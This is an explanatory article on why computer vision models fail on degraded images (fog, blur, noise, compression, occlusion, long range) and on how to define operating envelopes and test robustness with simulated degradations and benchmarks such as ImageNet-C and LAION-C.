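# Computer vision on degraded images, and the use of simulation to train and test it

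## Poor images and why vision models fail on them

Computer vision is the branch of computing that extracts information from images, such as which objects a photograph contains, where each one is, and which pixels belong to the road. Most current systems use neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers. Developers train a network by showing it many images with the right answers and adjusting those numbers until its answers match. A trained network can work very well on clear photographs and still fail on degraded images, which have lost information or changed somewhere between the scene and the model.

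*A Systematic Review of Robustness in Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (Drenkow, Sani and colleagues, 2021) describes how images can be degraded in the scene (weather, lighting, objects blocking the view), in the sensor (noise, lens distortion) and in later processing such as compression. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) lists physical causes: sensors produce more noise in low light, moving objects smear, and objects outside the focal plane blur.

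In the studies that Drenkow and colleagues reviewed, which run to July 2021, accuracy was often 30 to 40% lower on naturally degraded images than on clean ones. Models have changed a good deal since then, but *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026), a review from the Dutch and Swedish defence research institutes, still reports losses on unfamiliar data. These losses also occur in foundation models, the large models that developers pretrain on very many images and then adapt to particular tasks.

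### What a vision model outputs

A classifier labels the image as a whole, usually with a score for each of its classes ("truck 0.8, bus 0.1"). An object detector draws a box around each object and gives it a class and a confidence score. A segmentation model labels individual pixels. Semantic segmentation gives every pixel a class, so two overlapping trucks merge into one "truck" region. Instance segmentation also separates the pixels of one truck from those of the other.

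More detailed outputs need labels that take more work to make. *Microsoft COCO* (Lin, Maire and colleagues, 2014) introduced a collection of everyday scenes that became a standard test for detectors. Paid online workers outlined 2.5 million objects in its 328,000 images. Outlining took over 22 hours per 1,000 objects, or about 55,000 hours for that step alone.

### How to score a detector

Scoring a classifier only requires counting its correct labels. A detector is harder to score because it can also put the right label in the wrong place, miss an object, or report one that isn't there, and its score has to account for all of these errors.

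The usual measure of placement is intersection over union (IoU), the area that the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover together. Suppose the true box around a truck is 100 pixels wide and 50 high, and the detector draws a box of the same size 20 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 80 × 50 = 4,000 pixels and together cover 6,000, so the IoU is 0.67. The detection counts as a hit if the required IoU is 0.5, but as a miss if it is 0.75.

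*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation of Object Detectors* (2021) gives the standard definitions of precision and recall. Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are right, and recall is the share of the real objects that the detector found. The table shows an example in which a detector draws five boxes on a test set with four trucks. It ranks the boxes by confidence and recalculates precision and recall as each one is added.

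| Confidence of the box | Right? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | yes | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | no | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.30 | no | 0.60 | 0.75 |

Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall. One common way to compute it uses the highest precision reached at each level of recall or beyond. Here that precision is 1.00 up to a recall of 0.50, then 0.75 up to a recall of 0.75, then 0 because the detector never found the fourth truck. The area is 0.50 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.69. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of this figure over all classes, usually on a scale from 0 to 100. If the same detector scored 81 on buses, its mAP over the two classes would be 75.

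The required overlap matters when comparing published scores. mAP50 counts a detection as correct if its IoU is at least 0.5. The COCO convention, PyTorch's default, averages the results at ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, so the same detector scores lower.

If fog hides the truck that the detector found with confidence 0.60, average precision for trucks drops from 69 to 50. Milder fog might leave the truck visible but shift its box, which would lower the COCO figure and perhaps leave mAP50 unchanged. Both figures average over all confidence thresholds, so they don't show the errors at the one threshold a user has to choose.

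### Distribution shift

Let x be an image and y the right answer for it. Training images follow some distribution P(x). For example, most might be taken in daylight and at eye level. The kind of distribution shift that matters most for degraded images is covariate shift, in which P(x) changes between training and use while P(y|x), the right answer for a given image, stays the same. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates this with a classifier that learns cats and dogs from photographs and is then given cartoons. The cartoons look quite different from the photographs, but the correct label for a cat is still "cat".

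*A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) defines label shift as a change in P(y), the frequency of the labels, while P(x|y), the appearance of each class, stays the same. For example, a detector trained on civilian roads, where cars far outnumber trucks, may be used on a supply route where most vehicles are trucks. Such a detector typically leans toward labeling ambiguous vehicles as cars, because cars were more common in its training data. Wang and colleagues also list concept shift, in which the link between image and label changes. If one side captures the other's tanks, the same picture may need the label "friendly" instead of "hostile".

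Drenkow and colleagues don't count bad weather as a shift. They treat a snow-covered street sign as a rare sample from the same distribution as the training images, and keep "shift" for real changes such as moving the camera to another country. The disagreement is partly about terminology, but their definition explains why developers overlook the problem. If one image in a hundred is foggy and the model gets half of those wrong, the fog lowers average accuracy by only half a percentage point, which developers are unlikely to notice until the model is used on a foggy day.

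Thick enough fog can remove all trace of a truck from an image, and even the best possible model could then only guess from the surroundings. Some of the performance lost on degraded images therefore can't be recovered, and a fair test has to separate that part from the part a better model would recover.

### Shortcuts

Vision models do poorly on images that people can still read in large part because training rewards the use of any feature that predicts the label, whether or not a person would regard it as part of the object. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails under harder conditions. In its best-known example, a network learns to use grass as a predictor of "cow" because most photographed cows stand on grass, and then fails to recognise a cow on a beach. The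 paper also describes a pneumonia detector that did poorly on X-rays from new hospitals because it had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token in the scan, and combined that with the hospital's pneumonia rate.

A toy experiment in the same paper shows how ordinary testing misses this. The researchers trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using images in which stars appeared only at top right or bottom left and moons only in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same layout. When the layout changed, its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned position and ignored shape. Nothing in the training images indicated that shape was what mattered. A test set that developers split off at random from their own collection misses this kind of error because it contains the same coincidences as the training images.

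*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) found that ResNet50, an older standard network, relies more on local shape than on texture, the fine surface pattern of an object. The researchers removed one cue at a time from 800 images in 16 everyday categories and measured how much accuracy survived. ResNet50 kept 80% of its accuracy when they smoothed the texture away, but only 28% when they cut each image into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the tiles, which breaks up local shape. On the shuffled images, people kept 76% of their accuracy, the same network with a modern training recipe kept 62%, and CLIP, a model that learned from pairs of images and captions, matched the human figure. The standard view for years had been that networks rely mainly on texture, because standard networks labelled composite pictures, such as a cat with an elephant's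 skin, as an elephant. The researchers object that those composites spread the texture over the background as well, so more of the picture was evidence for the elephant.

The texture explanation was too simple, and the weakness comes at least partly from training. But the images were easy, since a ResNet50 had already classified most of them with high confidence, and the balance of cues differs by field. Burgert and colleagues found that smoothing the texture substantially reduced performance on each of five collections of aerial and satellite images. This is a problem for overhead reconnaissance, where haze and blur routinely smooth texture, though many of the classes were types of land, such as fields and housing, and the results may differ for vehicles. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (Şirin, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports that in subjects that depend on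 texture, networks also use a shortcut based on low-frequency content, the broad, slow changes of brightness and colour across an image. Removing this content raised accuracy by up to 40% on shifted images.

Degradation interferes with all of these cues. Snow turns the grass white, fog flattens texture, sensor noise adds false texture, and a fallen branch breaks up local shape. A model that relied on the damaged cue may fail even though the image still contains plenty of evidence for the right answer.

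Larger models and more data help, though unevenly. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) tested foundation models on objects with misleading backgrounds. Without further training, CLIP and the segmentation model SAM3 did worse than a plain baseline. On a test with dog breeds, several others did about as well as methods designed to handle misleading backgrounds. The paper attributes this to the many dogs in pretraining collections, but few collections contain many armoured vehicles. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) cites evidence that learning from images and captions itself encourages a model to associate objects with their backgrounds.

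Vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and answer in text, make related mistakes. For *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 124 real images in which a misleading detail points to a wrong answer, such as a person who carries ski poles but is walking. All 15 models they tested, which newer models have since replaced, scored below the 40.7% expected from random guessing, compared with 64 to 85% on ordinary questions from the same sources. The scores are low partly because the researchers built the set from questions that GPT-4o, one of the 15, had already got wrong. The set therefore shows that models share these errors, but not how common the errors are. When Yang and colleagues trained one model to resist misleading details, it improved greatly on new examples, but its score on ordinary questions fell by about 14%, which suggests that some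 of its earlier correct answers had depended on shortcuts.

It is also hard to remove a bad cue's influence after the fact. In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) ran classifiers on pairs of images, one with a cue, such as a background, and one without it. They then copied the internal values at the cue's location from the run without the cue into the run with it, one layer at a time. The swap undid the cue's effect on the answer in early layers but did little in later ones, because the influence had already spread to the rest of the network.

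### Four kinds of trouble

Several different problems go by the name of "poor images", and they call for different tests.

Accidental degradation comes from weather, darkness, optics, sensors and compression. Much of it follows known physics, so an algorithm can imitate it on a clean image at a set strength. This imitation is called a corruption, and researchers can compare a model's predictions before and after applying it.

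Vision models can fail on sharp images when the scene or viewpoint is unfamiliar. Lin and colleagues noted that a web search for "bike" returns bicycles in profile, unobstructed and near the centre of the photo, and argued that recognition systems struggled with objects shown any other way. A drone photo of a bicycle under a tree has no "clean" version to compare it with.

Deliberate alteration includes camouflage, decoys and adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed to make a model err. Unlike fog, an opponent looks for a model's weakest point, so the model's average performance is a poor guide to how well it will handle these inputs.

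The sim-to-real gap is the difference between simulated and real images. It is a distribution shift that developers create by training a model on simulated images and deploying it on real ones.

### Why military users have it worse

Military users face many of these problems at once, as do rescue services and inspectors to a lesser degree. The most obvious reason is range. With a camera that is 1,920 pixels across and has a 10-degree field of view, a 7-metre vehicle seen from the side spans about 26 pixels at 3 kilometres and eight at 10 kilometres. On the eight-pixel vehicle, a box that is three pixels off to one side has an IoU of only 0.45 and counts as a miss. On an object 100 pixels wide, the same error would give an IoU of 0.94.

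The sensors are often unusual too. Hofmeijer and colleagues warn that the image encoders in VLMs learned mainly from ordinary colour pictures and may suit thermal imagery poorly. They add that large, representative military datasets are often too expensive or impossible to collect. The makers of COCO had online workers label ordinary photos, but an army can't send classified footage to such workers. The owners of the objects of interest also try to hide them.

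Simulation is attractive because the program places every object and can therefore label it automatically, and because it can produce fog, night or a rare vehicle on demand. But a model may learn to rely on the renderer's quirks as another shortcut, and test results from simulation may not hold outside it.

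## Describing the conditions a system must work in

Nobody can test a requirement such as "must work in bad weather", because it sets no limit on how bad. The first step is therefore to define the operating envelope, the range of conditions in which a system must work, in measurable quantities such as distance, visibility and light level. Testers can then set these quantities in a simulator, and field crews can record them during trials. To find the right quantities, it helps to follow the light from the scene to the model and ask what is lost at each stage.

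### From the scene to the model

Haze blocks some of the light that travels from an object to the camera and adds scattered daylight in its place. The standard formula for the brightness of one pixel is

I = J·t + A(1 − t), where t = exp(−βd)

I is the brightness that reaches the camera, J is the brightness in clear air, and A is the brightness of the haze itself. The transmission t is the share of the object's light that gets through. It falls as the distance d or β increases, where β measures how strongly the air scatters and absorbs light. Weather reports give the visibility V instead of β, and V = 3.912/β. The constant is 3.912 because visibility is defined as the distance at which 2% of an object's contrast remains, and exp(−3.912) = 0.02.

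Haze adds the same amount of light to an object and to the ground beside it, so the difference in brightness between them is the clear-air difference multiplied by t. At 2 km visibility, only about 14% of contrast survives 1 km of haze, so a truck that is 50 grey levels brighter than the road in clear air appears only seven levels brighter. Software can restore the contrast by multiplying it by about seven, but this amplifies the noise equally. The formula also requires a distance for every pixel. That distance is nearly constant when the camera looks straight down, but in a view along a road it increases from the bottom of the picture to the top.

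The camera's geometry determines how many pixels an object gets. Ground sample distance (GSD), the width of ground that one pixel covers, is

GSD = pixel pitch × range / focal length

where pixel pitch is the spacing between pixels on the sensor. With 3.45 µm pixels and a 50 mm lens, each pixel covers 6.9 cm at 1 km, so a 7 m vehicle seen from the side spans about 101 pixels. At 3 km it spans 34.

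A blurred image holds less detail than its pixels could record. Diffraction makes even a perfect lens spread each point of light slightly. In *Remote Sensor Design for Visual Recognition with Convolutional Neural Networks*, Jaffe, Zelinski and Sakla (2019) compare this spread with the pixel size using a ratio called optical Q. It equals λF/p, where λ is the wavelength of the light, F is the f-number (the focal length divided by the width of the lens opening) and p is the pixel pitch. For blue light, their example camera has a Q of about 0.5 at f/4 and 1.0 at f/8. A low Q gives a bright, sharp image but can produce false patterns where detail is too fine for the pixels. Poor focus and air turbulence add more blur.

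Movement during the exposure smears the image. If the example camera turns at one degree per second during a 10-millisecond exposure, it smears every point across 2.5 pixels, whatever the range. A vehicle crossing the view at 20 metres per second moves 20 cm in that time, which is about three pixels at 1 km and one at 3 km.

A shorter exposure reduces the smear but collects less light, so the image is noisier. Light arrives as separate photons at random moments, so the count in a pixel that collects N electrons on average varies by about √N. The signal is therefore 100 times the noise at 10,000 electrons, but only 10 times the noise at 100. The electronics add read noise, which matters mostly in low light. With the 12.5 electrons of read noise that Jaffe and colleagues assumed for their simulated sensor, the signal-to-noise ratio drops from 10 to about 6 at 100 electrons but barely changes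 at 10,000.

The camera's processor then fills in colours, adjusts brightness, sharpens edges and smooths noise, and the smoothing can erase a vehicle a few pixels wide. Compression discards detail whose loss people are unlikely to notice, but detectors may depend on that detail. *Image Quality Analysis*, a research page on surveillance video, reports that the mAP of older detectors fell significantly under compression before the damage was highly visible to people. A poor radio link can then lose blocks of the picture or whole frames.

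Occlusion can occur on the lens or in the scene. Dirt on the lens covers the same part of every frame, whereas a tree covers different parts of a vehicle as the camera moves. A description of operating conditions should therefore list the two types separately.

### Scales made for human interpreters

Military engineers have rated cameras for decades by what a person can make out in the picture. The oldest scale still in wide use is the Johnson criteria, which the US Army researcher John Johnson devised in 1958. Johnson measured how many cycles, or pairs of light and dark bars, a camera had to resolve across a target for observers to succeed half the time. One cycle takes at least two pixels. Sjaardema, Smith and Birch (2015), in *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria*, give the later formula for other numbers of cycles:

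P = (N/N₅₀)^E / (1 + (N/N₅₀)^E), where E = 2.7 + 0.7(N/N₅₀)

P is the probability of success given unlimited time, N is the number of cycles across the target, and N₅₀ is the number needed for 50% success. The table applies the formula to the example camera and a vehicle 2.5 m high. Cycles are counted across the height because the usual practice is to use the shorter side, and the table's values are for the best case, in which every two pixels resolve a full cycle.

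| Task | Cycles for 50% success | Predicted success at 3 km | Predicted success at 10 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection: something of military interest is there | 1.0 | over 99% | 91% |
| Orientation: which way it faces | 1.4 | over 99% | 72% |
| Recognition: a tank or a jeep | 4.0 | 82% | 8% |
| Identification: which model of tank | 6.4 | 45% | 3% |

In an envelope, "finds vehicles at 10 km" and "recognises tanks at 10 km" are very different requirements. The percentages are rough even for people. Sjaardema and colleagues cite a 1969 experiment on reading letters and numbers in which individual scores ran from 50% to 97%, and note that the background and viewing angle also change the result. *New metric for predicting target acquisition performance* (Vollmerhausen, Jacobs and Driggers, 2004) called the criteria "fundamentally flawed" because they depend only on the finest pattern a camera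 resolves. Two cameras with the same limit therefore get the same score even if one shows all the coarser detail much more faintly.

For images from aircraft and satellites, analysts use the National Imagery Interpretability Rating Scale (NIIRS), which dates from 1974. It runs from 0, for an image nobody can interpret, to 9, for one that shows objects at the scale of centimetres. Camera designers predict the rating with the General Image Quality Equation, whose fifth version is

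NIIRS = A₀ + A₁ log₁₀(GSD) + A₂[1 − exp(A₃/SNR)] log₁₀(RER) + A₄(log₁₀ RER)⁴ + A₅/SNR

SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio, RER (relative edge response) measures how sharp edges look, and A₀ to A₅ are constants that researchers fitted to ratings by human analysts.

Jaffe and colleagues tested whether the equation can also be used to choose the best camera for a neural network. They degraded 35,000 satellite images of 35 kinds of site to imitate telescopes of different designs, then retrained networks on each design's images. With a fixed lens opening, a longer focal length produces finer pixels but gives each one less light, so more detail comes with more noise. The equation's scores were highest at an average optical Q, which rises with focal length, of 0.84, but the networks performed best at 0.48, where the images were coarser and less noisy.

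Networks trained only on everyday photographs performed best at 0.83, close to the value the equation gave, though they did far worse overall. Training on satellite images therefore at least partly determined where the other networks performed best. The best focal length also depended on the object. It was 0.3 m for swimming pools and 0.8 m for solar farms. Jaffe and colleagues suggest that a pool's bright blue is still visible at low resolution, while a solar farm's grid pattern is visible only with fine pixels.

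The comparison was with an equation, not with human analysts, and most of the designs had a Q below 1, where the equation isn't meant to apply. The networks also date from 2019 or earlier. Later work suggests the same thing, however. *A bound on performance for object detection and classification for machine learning* (Irvine, Tanis and colleagues, 2024) describes the link between NIIRS and the performance of learned models as "tenuous" at best, and *Quantifying image quality attributes for training and testing of machine learning methods* (Naeem, Vilt and colleagues, 2024) calls it weak. The two papers share an author, so their opinions are not really independent.

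*Understanding Image Quality for Deep Learning-Based Computer Vision* (Bergstrom, 2023) is more positive about the equation. It found that an equation of the same form can predict how a network's performance changes as images degrade, although other formulas generally worked as well or better. Performance fell fairly smoothly as blur and noise increased and, under a range of conditions, depended little on resolution. Both findings can be true if pixel size, sharpness and noise affect networks as well as people, but in different proportions. An envelope for a vision model should therefore state those three quantities directly, because a required NIIRS level could hide the one that matters most.

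Irvine and colleagues propose replacing the rating with an estimate of how often even an ideal classifier would confuse different classes of object. They would pass detailed signatures of each class through a model of the camera to measure the loss that no classifier can recover. Thermal cameras also lack a standard rating method for cases where an algorithm uses the images, Wegner, Wiehn and Keßler (2025) write in *Thermal imager performance evaluation with recorded infrared images*. Their candidate method uses a small network that identifies which way a triangle points. In an earlier simulation, the network's performance fell about as much as that of YOLO, a widely used family of object detectors.

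### Classifying degradations by cause

Even a long list of conditions can miss something, so it helps to check it against a classification scheme. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (Becker, Weiss and colleagues, 2026) classifies each degradation by its main cause and its main visible effect. The four causes are the environment, the sensor and optics, image processing and compression, and data transfer faults. The eleven effects include noise, blur, occlusion and changes of colour. Together, the causes and effects yield twelve groups, such as sensor noise and lens blur.

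The cause of the damage matters because a detector that works on one kind of blur may fail on another that looks similar. Blur from poor focus depends on how far away an object is, camera shake smears the image in one direction, and smoothing by the camera's processor is often uniform across the picture.

Becker and colleagues also warn against relying on the severity levels in testing software, which usually run from 1 to 5. They measured the damage at each level by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which compares a degraded image with the original and is lower when the damage is worse. "Gaussian blur" at level 1 had a PSNR of 27.5 decibels in one toolkit and 50 (no measurable change) in another, though at level 5 both were about 21. In the second toolkit, five of the 24 degradations caused no measurable change at any level, so a model tested on them would look perfectly robust. The same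 toolkit's JPEG compression had a PSNR of about 5 decibels at its mildest setting, which is implausibly severe and suggests a fault in the software or the measurement. Testers should inspect and measure their degraded images before trusting a result.

PSNR still can't replace a detection test. Becker and colleagues describe image quality and task performance as "coupled but not interchangeable", meaning that a filter can make a picture look better without helping a detector, or even while harming it. Their experiments support this point less directly than the warning about severity levels, because they used computed measures of quality and collected no human ratings. These measures also need a clean original, which a photograph taken in real fog doesn't have.

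### Turning the envelope into test images

Once the envelope is in physical units, software can turn existing photographs into test images. Kitware's open-source *Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK)*, developed with funding from the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, does this. Because it works on real images, it needs no 3D model of the scene. It simulates sensor effects with pyBSM (Python Based Sensor Model), which calculates how a particular camera would have recorded the scene.

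The user gives pyBSM a good image and its ground sample distance (GSD), then describes the sensor (pixel pitch, focal length, lens opening, noise) and the situation (altitude, distance, visibility, wind). pyBSM's *Image Formation Concepts* explains that each source of blur has a transfer function, which gives the share of contrast that survives at each level of detail. pyBSM multiplies these functions, so if the lens passes 60% of the contrast in a fine pattern and vibration passes 50%, 30% remains. It also models the conversion of light into electrons, the noise and the rounding to digital values.

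Because the settings are in physical units, their effect can be calculated for a particular camera. Kitware's introductory example simulates vibration of 8 millionths of a radian. On the 50 mm camera that is about a tenth of a pixel, but with a 500 mm lens it would be more than one pixel.

Wrong settings are easy to miss. In pyBSM, read noise, vibration and drift are zero unless the user sets them, so an incomplete description simulates an unrealistically good camera. An example in the documentation lists a focal length of 35 mm for a 200 mm lens, which would make each pixel cover nearly six times too much ground. The method also treats the starting image as perfect and can only make it worse, so the original has to be clearly better than the camera under test.

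There is little evidence that NRTK's images resemble real ones. NRTK's *Validation and Trust*, last updated on 26 February 2026, states that the code has been verified to compute what it should, give the same output each time, check its input values and work with related tools. It lists realism, tests against real datasets and independent validation as still in progress. The page describes the results as "indicative rather than authoritative" and advises against using them for certification or precise predictions, or as the only form of validation. The default settings are for ordinary colour images, so thermal and radar sensors need their own settings.

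For independent validation, the page cites three conference presentations in spring 2026. At least one was by an employee of Kitware, the toolkit's maker. Kitware's *NAML 2026* (2026) lists that talk, on tests with maritime images, in a restricted session and gives no results. pyBSM's *Introduction* cites a 2018 validation paper on the underlying sensor model, but that paper predates NRTK, so it can't cover the effects NRTK has added.

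The most useful missing evidence would come from photographing the same objects in good and bad conditions, using NRTK to degrade the good images to imitate the bad ones, and checking whether a detector's performance drops by the same amount on both. In February 2026 the NRTK project planned a comparison of this kind for long-range video of people. Until such results are public, NRTK is better for identifying which conditions reduce a model's performance than for predicting its score in the field.

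### A sample test matrix

A test matrix lists the conditions to test and the severity of each. The matrix below is for the example camera and a 7 m vehicle. Its values are illustrative, and a real project would take its own from weather records, camera data sheets and trial footage.

| Factor | Mild | Medium | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 1 km (101 pixels) | 2 km (51 pixels) | 3 km (34 pixels) |
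| Visibility, tested at 1 km | 23 km (84% of contrast left) | 5 km (46%) | 2 km (14%) |
| Light per pixel | 10,000 electrons | 1,000 electrons | 100 electrons |
| Camera rotation during a 10 ms exposure | 0.4° per second (1 pixel) | 1° per second (2.5 pixels) | 4° per second (10 pixels) |
| Video bit rate | 8 Mbit/s | 4 Mbit/s | 1 Mbit/s |
| Lost data packets | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| Share of vehicle hidden | 10% | 30% | 60% |

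NRTK's *Concepts of Robustness in Computer Vision* recommends deciding before the test how much performance loss is acceptable. It also advises looking for cliffs, where a small change in conditions causes a sudden drop in performance. Testing a condition at only three levels can miss a cliff, so testers should add more levels wherever the score falls sharply between two of them.

Testing one factor at a time isn't enough, because the effects of several can multiply. Suppose a vehicle differs from the road by 2,000 electrons in a pixel that collects 10,000, so the difference is 20 times the photon noise. Haze that leaves 10% of the contrast cuts this to twice the noise, and so does dusk that leaves 1% of the light. Together they cut it to a fifth of the noise, which is too little to detect the vehicle from any single pixel.

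Testing every combination in the table would take 2,187 runs, so it makes sense to choose a few whose conditions occur together in practice. Some combinations are too severe for any sensible set of operating conditions. At 2 km visibility, for example, a vehicle 3 km away keeps only 0.3% of its contrast. The order in which effects are applied also matters. In a real camera, the lens blurs the light before the sensor adds noise, and blurring an already noisy image would smooth the noise away. Testers should therefore apply haze first, then blur, noise, compression and data loss. According to NRTK, even a careful sequence may not reproduce effects that happen at the same time.

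| Combined case | Settings | What reaches the model |
|---|---|---|
| Hazy dusk | 2 km range, 5 km visibility, 1,000 electrons | 51 pixels, 21% of contrast, signal about 32 times the photon noise |
| Drone on a weak radio link | 2 km range, 1° per second, 1 Mbit/s, 1% of packets lost | 51 pixels with a 2.5-pixel smear, compression damage and gaps |
| Distant vehicle behind trees | 3 km range, 23 km visibility, 30% hidden | 34 pixels, partly covered, 60% of contrast |
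| Edge of the envelope | 3 km range, 5 km visibility, 100 electrons | 34 pixels, 10% of contrast, signal about 10 times the photon noise |

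## Measuring the loss with artificially degraded test images

Once testers have listed the conditions, they can measure how much performance a model loses under each one. The standard procedure is to take clean, labeled images, apply one corruption at a time, usually at five severities, and score the model on every version. The objects and labels stay the same, so any change in the score comes from the corruption. Testers don't have to take or label new photographs, so it is practical to repeat the test for every new model.

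### ImageNet-C and mean corruption error

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced a test called ImageNet-C, and later tests followed its design. It applies 15 corruptions to the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The corruptions are three kinds of noise (Gaussian, shot, impulse), four of blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom), four weather effects (snow, frost, fog, brightness) and four digital effects (contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression). Each is applied at five severities, which gives 75 versions of every image.

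Some corruptions are much harder than others, so raw error rates are difficult to compare across them. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a model's errors by those of AlexNet, an early neural network. For each corruption, the corruption error is

CE = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅)

where E₁ to E₅ are the model's error rates at the five severities and A₁ to A₅ are AlexNet's. Here is an example with invented error rates.

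| Severity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 2.66 |
| AlexNet | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 4.26 |

The corruption error is 2.66/4.26, or 62%. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of this figure over all 15 corruptions. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. ResNet-50, the network from the texture experiments, scored 76.7.

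mCE mixes how well a model does on clean images with how much it loses on corrupted ones. A second measure, relative mCE, separates the two by subtracting the clean error at each severity before dividing. Suppose the clean error is 0.24 for the model in the table and 0.435 for AlexNet. The model's error then rises by 0.29 on average and AlexNet's by 0.42, so the relative figure is 70%. Real networks of the time did worse on this measure. Between AlexNet and ResNet-50, clean error fell from 43.5% to 23.9%, but Hendrycks and Dietterich found almost no improvement in relative robustness. The newer networks made fewer errors on corrupted images mainly because they made fewer errors on all images.

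The average also gives every corruption the same weight, so elastic distortion, which stretches and squeezes small regions of the picture, counts as much as fog. A tester who has an operating envelope should weight the corruptions by how often they will occur and leave out those that can't occur.

A model used on video should also give stable answers from one frame to the next. The same paper introduced a test for this, ImageNet-P, made of sequences of more than 30 frames that differ only slightly, for example as the picture gradually tilts. The flip probability is the share of steps at which the predicted class changes. A model that changes its answer three times over 31 frames has a flip probability of 3/30, or 10%.

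### Scores for detectors

Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection*, applied the same 15 corruptions to three standard detection datasets. They use no reference model. Mean performance under corruption (mPC) is simply the detector's average score over the 75 combinations of corruption and severity, and relative performance under corruption (rPC) compares it with the clean score:

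rPC = mPC / clean score

| Detector | Dataset and score | Clean | mPC | rPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | PASCAL VOC, mAP50 | 80.5 | 48.6 | 60% |
| Faster R-CNN | COCO, mAP | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50% |
| Faster R-CNN | Cityscapes, mAP | 36.4 | 12.2 | 33% |
| Hybrid Task Cascade | COCO, mAP | 50.6 | 32.7 | 65% |

Faster R-CNN had almost the same score on clean images from COCO and Cityscapes, but it kept half of that score on degraded COCO images and a third on degraded Cityscapes images. Michaelis and colleagues note that the Cityscapes street scenes contain many small objects. This suggests that degradation would also cause large losses in long-range surveillance, where most objects are small. The PASCAL figure is less comparable, because mAP50 counts a detection as correct even if its box fits loosely.

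A detector can have a high rPC and still perform poorly on corrupted images. One whose score falls from 20 to 14 would keep 70% of its score, more than any detector in the table, but would still be far worse on corrupted images than Hybrid Task Cascade. A test report should therefore give the clean score, mPC and rPC together.

The benchmark results also suggest that detectors lose information in the backbone, which turns the image into internal features. Later stages use these features to find and label objects, so they can do little if the backbone has already lost an object. A bigger backbone raised Faster R-CNN's clean COCO score by 5.0 points and its corrupted score by 5.2. More elaborate later stages raised the clean score by about as much but the corrupted score by only half as much.

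These detectors are old, and so are most of the 12 in MMDetection's *Corruption Benchmarking*, which lists ratios of 50 to 65% on COCO. The page is still useful for its test script, which can run the whole procedure, or only particular corruptions or severities, on any detector in the MMDetection toolbox.

### Distortions that models haven't seen before

The networks of 2019 were trained mostly on ImageNet's clean photographs, so blur and noise were new to them. Many current models are trained on enormous collections of web images, including many that are blurred, noisy or heavily compressed. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched one such collection, LAION-400M, for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and easily found similarly degraded images. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) describes VLMs as fairly robust to many common corruptions, and gives the corruptions' presence in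 the training data as the probable reason.

A good score on ImageNet-C may therefore mean that a model copes well with unfamiliar damage, or only that it was trained on images with the same kinds of damage. The difference matters for a system used in the field, which will sooner or later encounter damage that nobody thought to test, but not for someone who only wants to know whether a model can handle blur.

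Li and colleagues designed six distortions that should be very rare even on the web. They applied each at five strengths to 273 images in each of 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair, which gave over 130,000 test images. They tested 58 vision models, as well as the VLMs GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. For comparison, 19 people in a darkened booth completed a total of 11,400 trials, in each of which they saw an image for 2.5 seconds and picked one of 16 icons. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five strengths. The last column is the highest score among the 18 models the paper lists individually.

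| Distortion | What it does | Average person | Best person | Best listed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with another photo of similar colour | 50.8 | 58.0 | 53.6 |
| Glitched | Shifts regions sideways and separates the colours | 71.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the picture in short line segments | 43.6 | 55.3 | 58.2 |
| Luminance checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate squares | 53.1 | 63.4 | 98.6 |
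| Geometric shapes | Covers the picture with circles, stars and squares | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 |
| Stickers | Pastes on small patches of other photos | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 |

The best single model, a large network called EVA, averaged 67.5% over the six distortions. The best human scores averaged 55.2%, and the average person scored 47.0%. A ResNet-50 scored 19.9%. A few years earlier, people had easily beaten every model in this kind of test, and Li and colleagues call the reversal a paradigm shift.

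Nearly all of the models' advantage came from three of the six distortions, though. On the other three (mosaic, glitched and vertical-line images), the best people and the best models were about level. The human figures are also based on only about six people per distortion, because each observer saw only two distortions.

Models and people also made different mistakes. The models' agreement with people was mostly between 0.15 and 0.45, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 means errors on exactly the same images. At the highest strength, stickers hid about 92% of the object on average, and some models still named it correctly. Li and colleagues suspect that these models used the remaining background. If so, part of the models' lead might disappear when objects are in unusual places.

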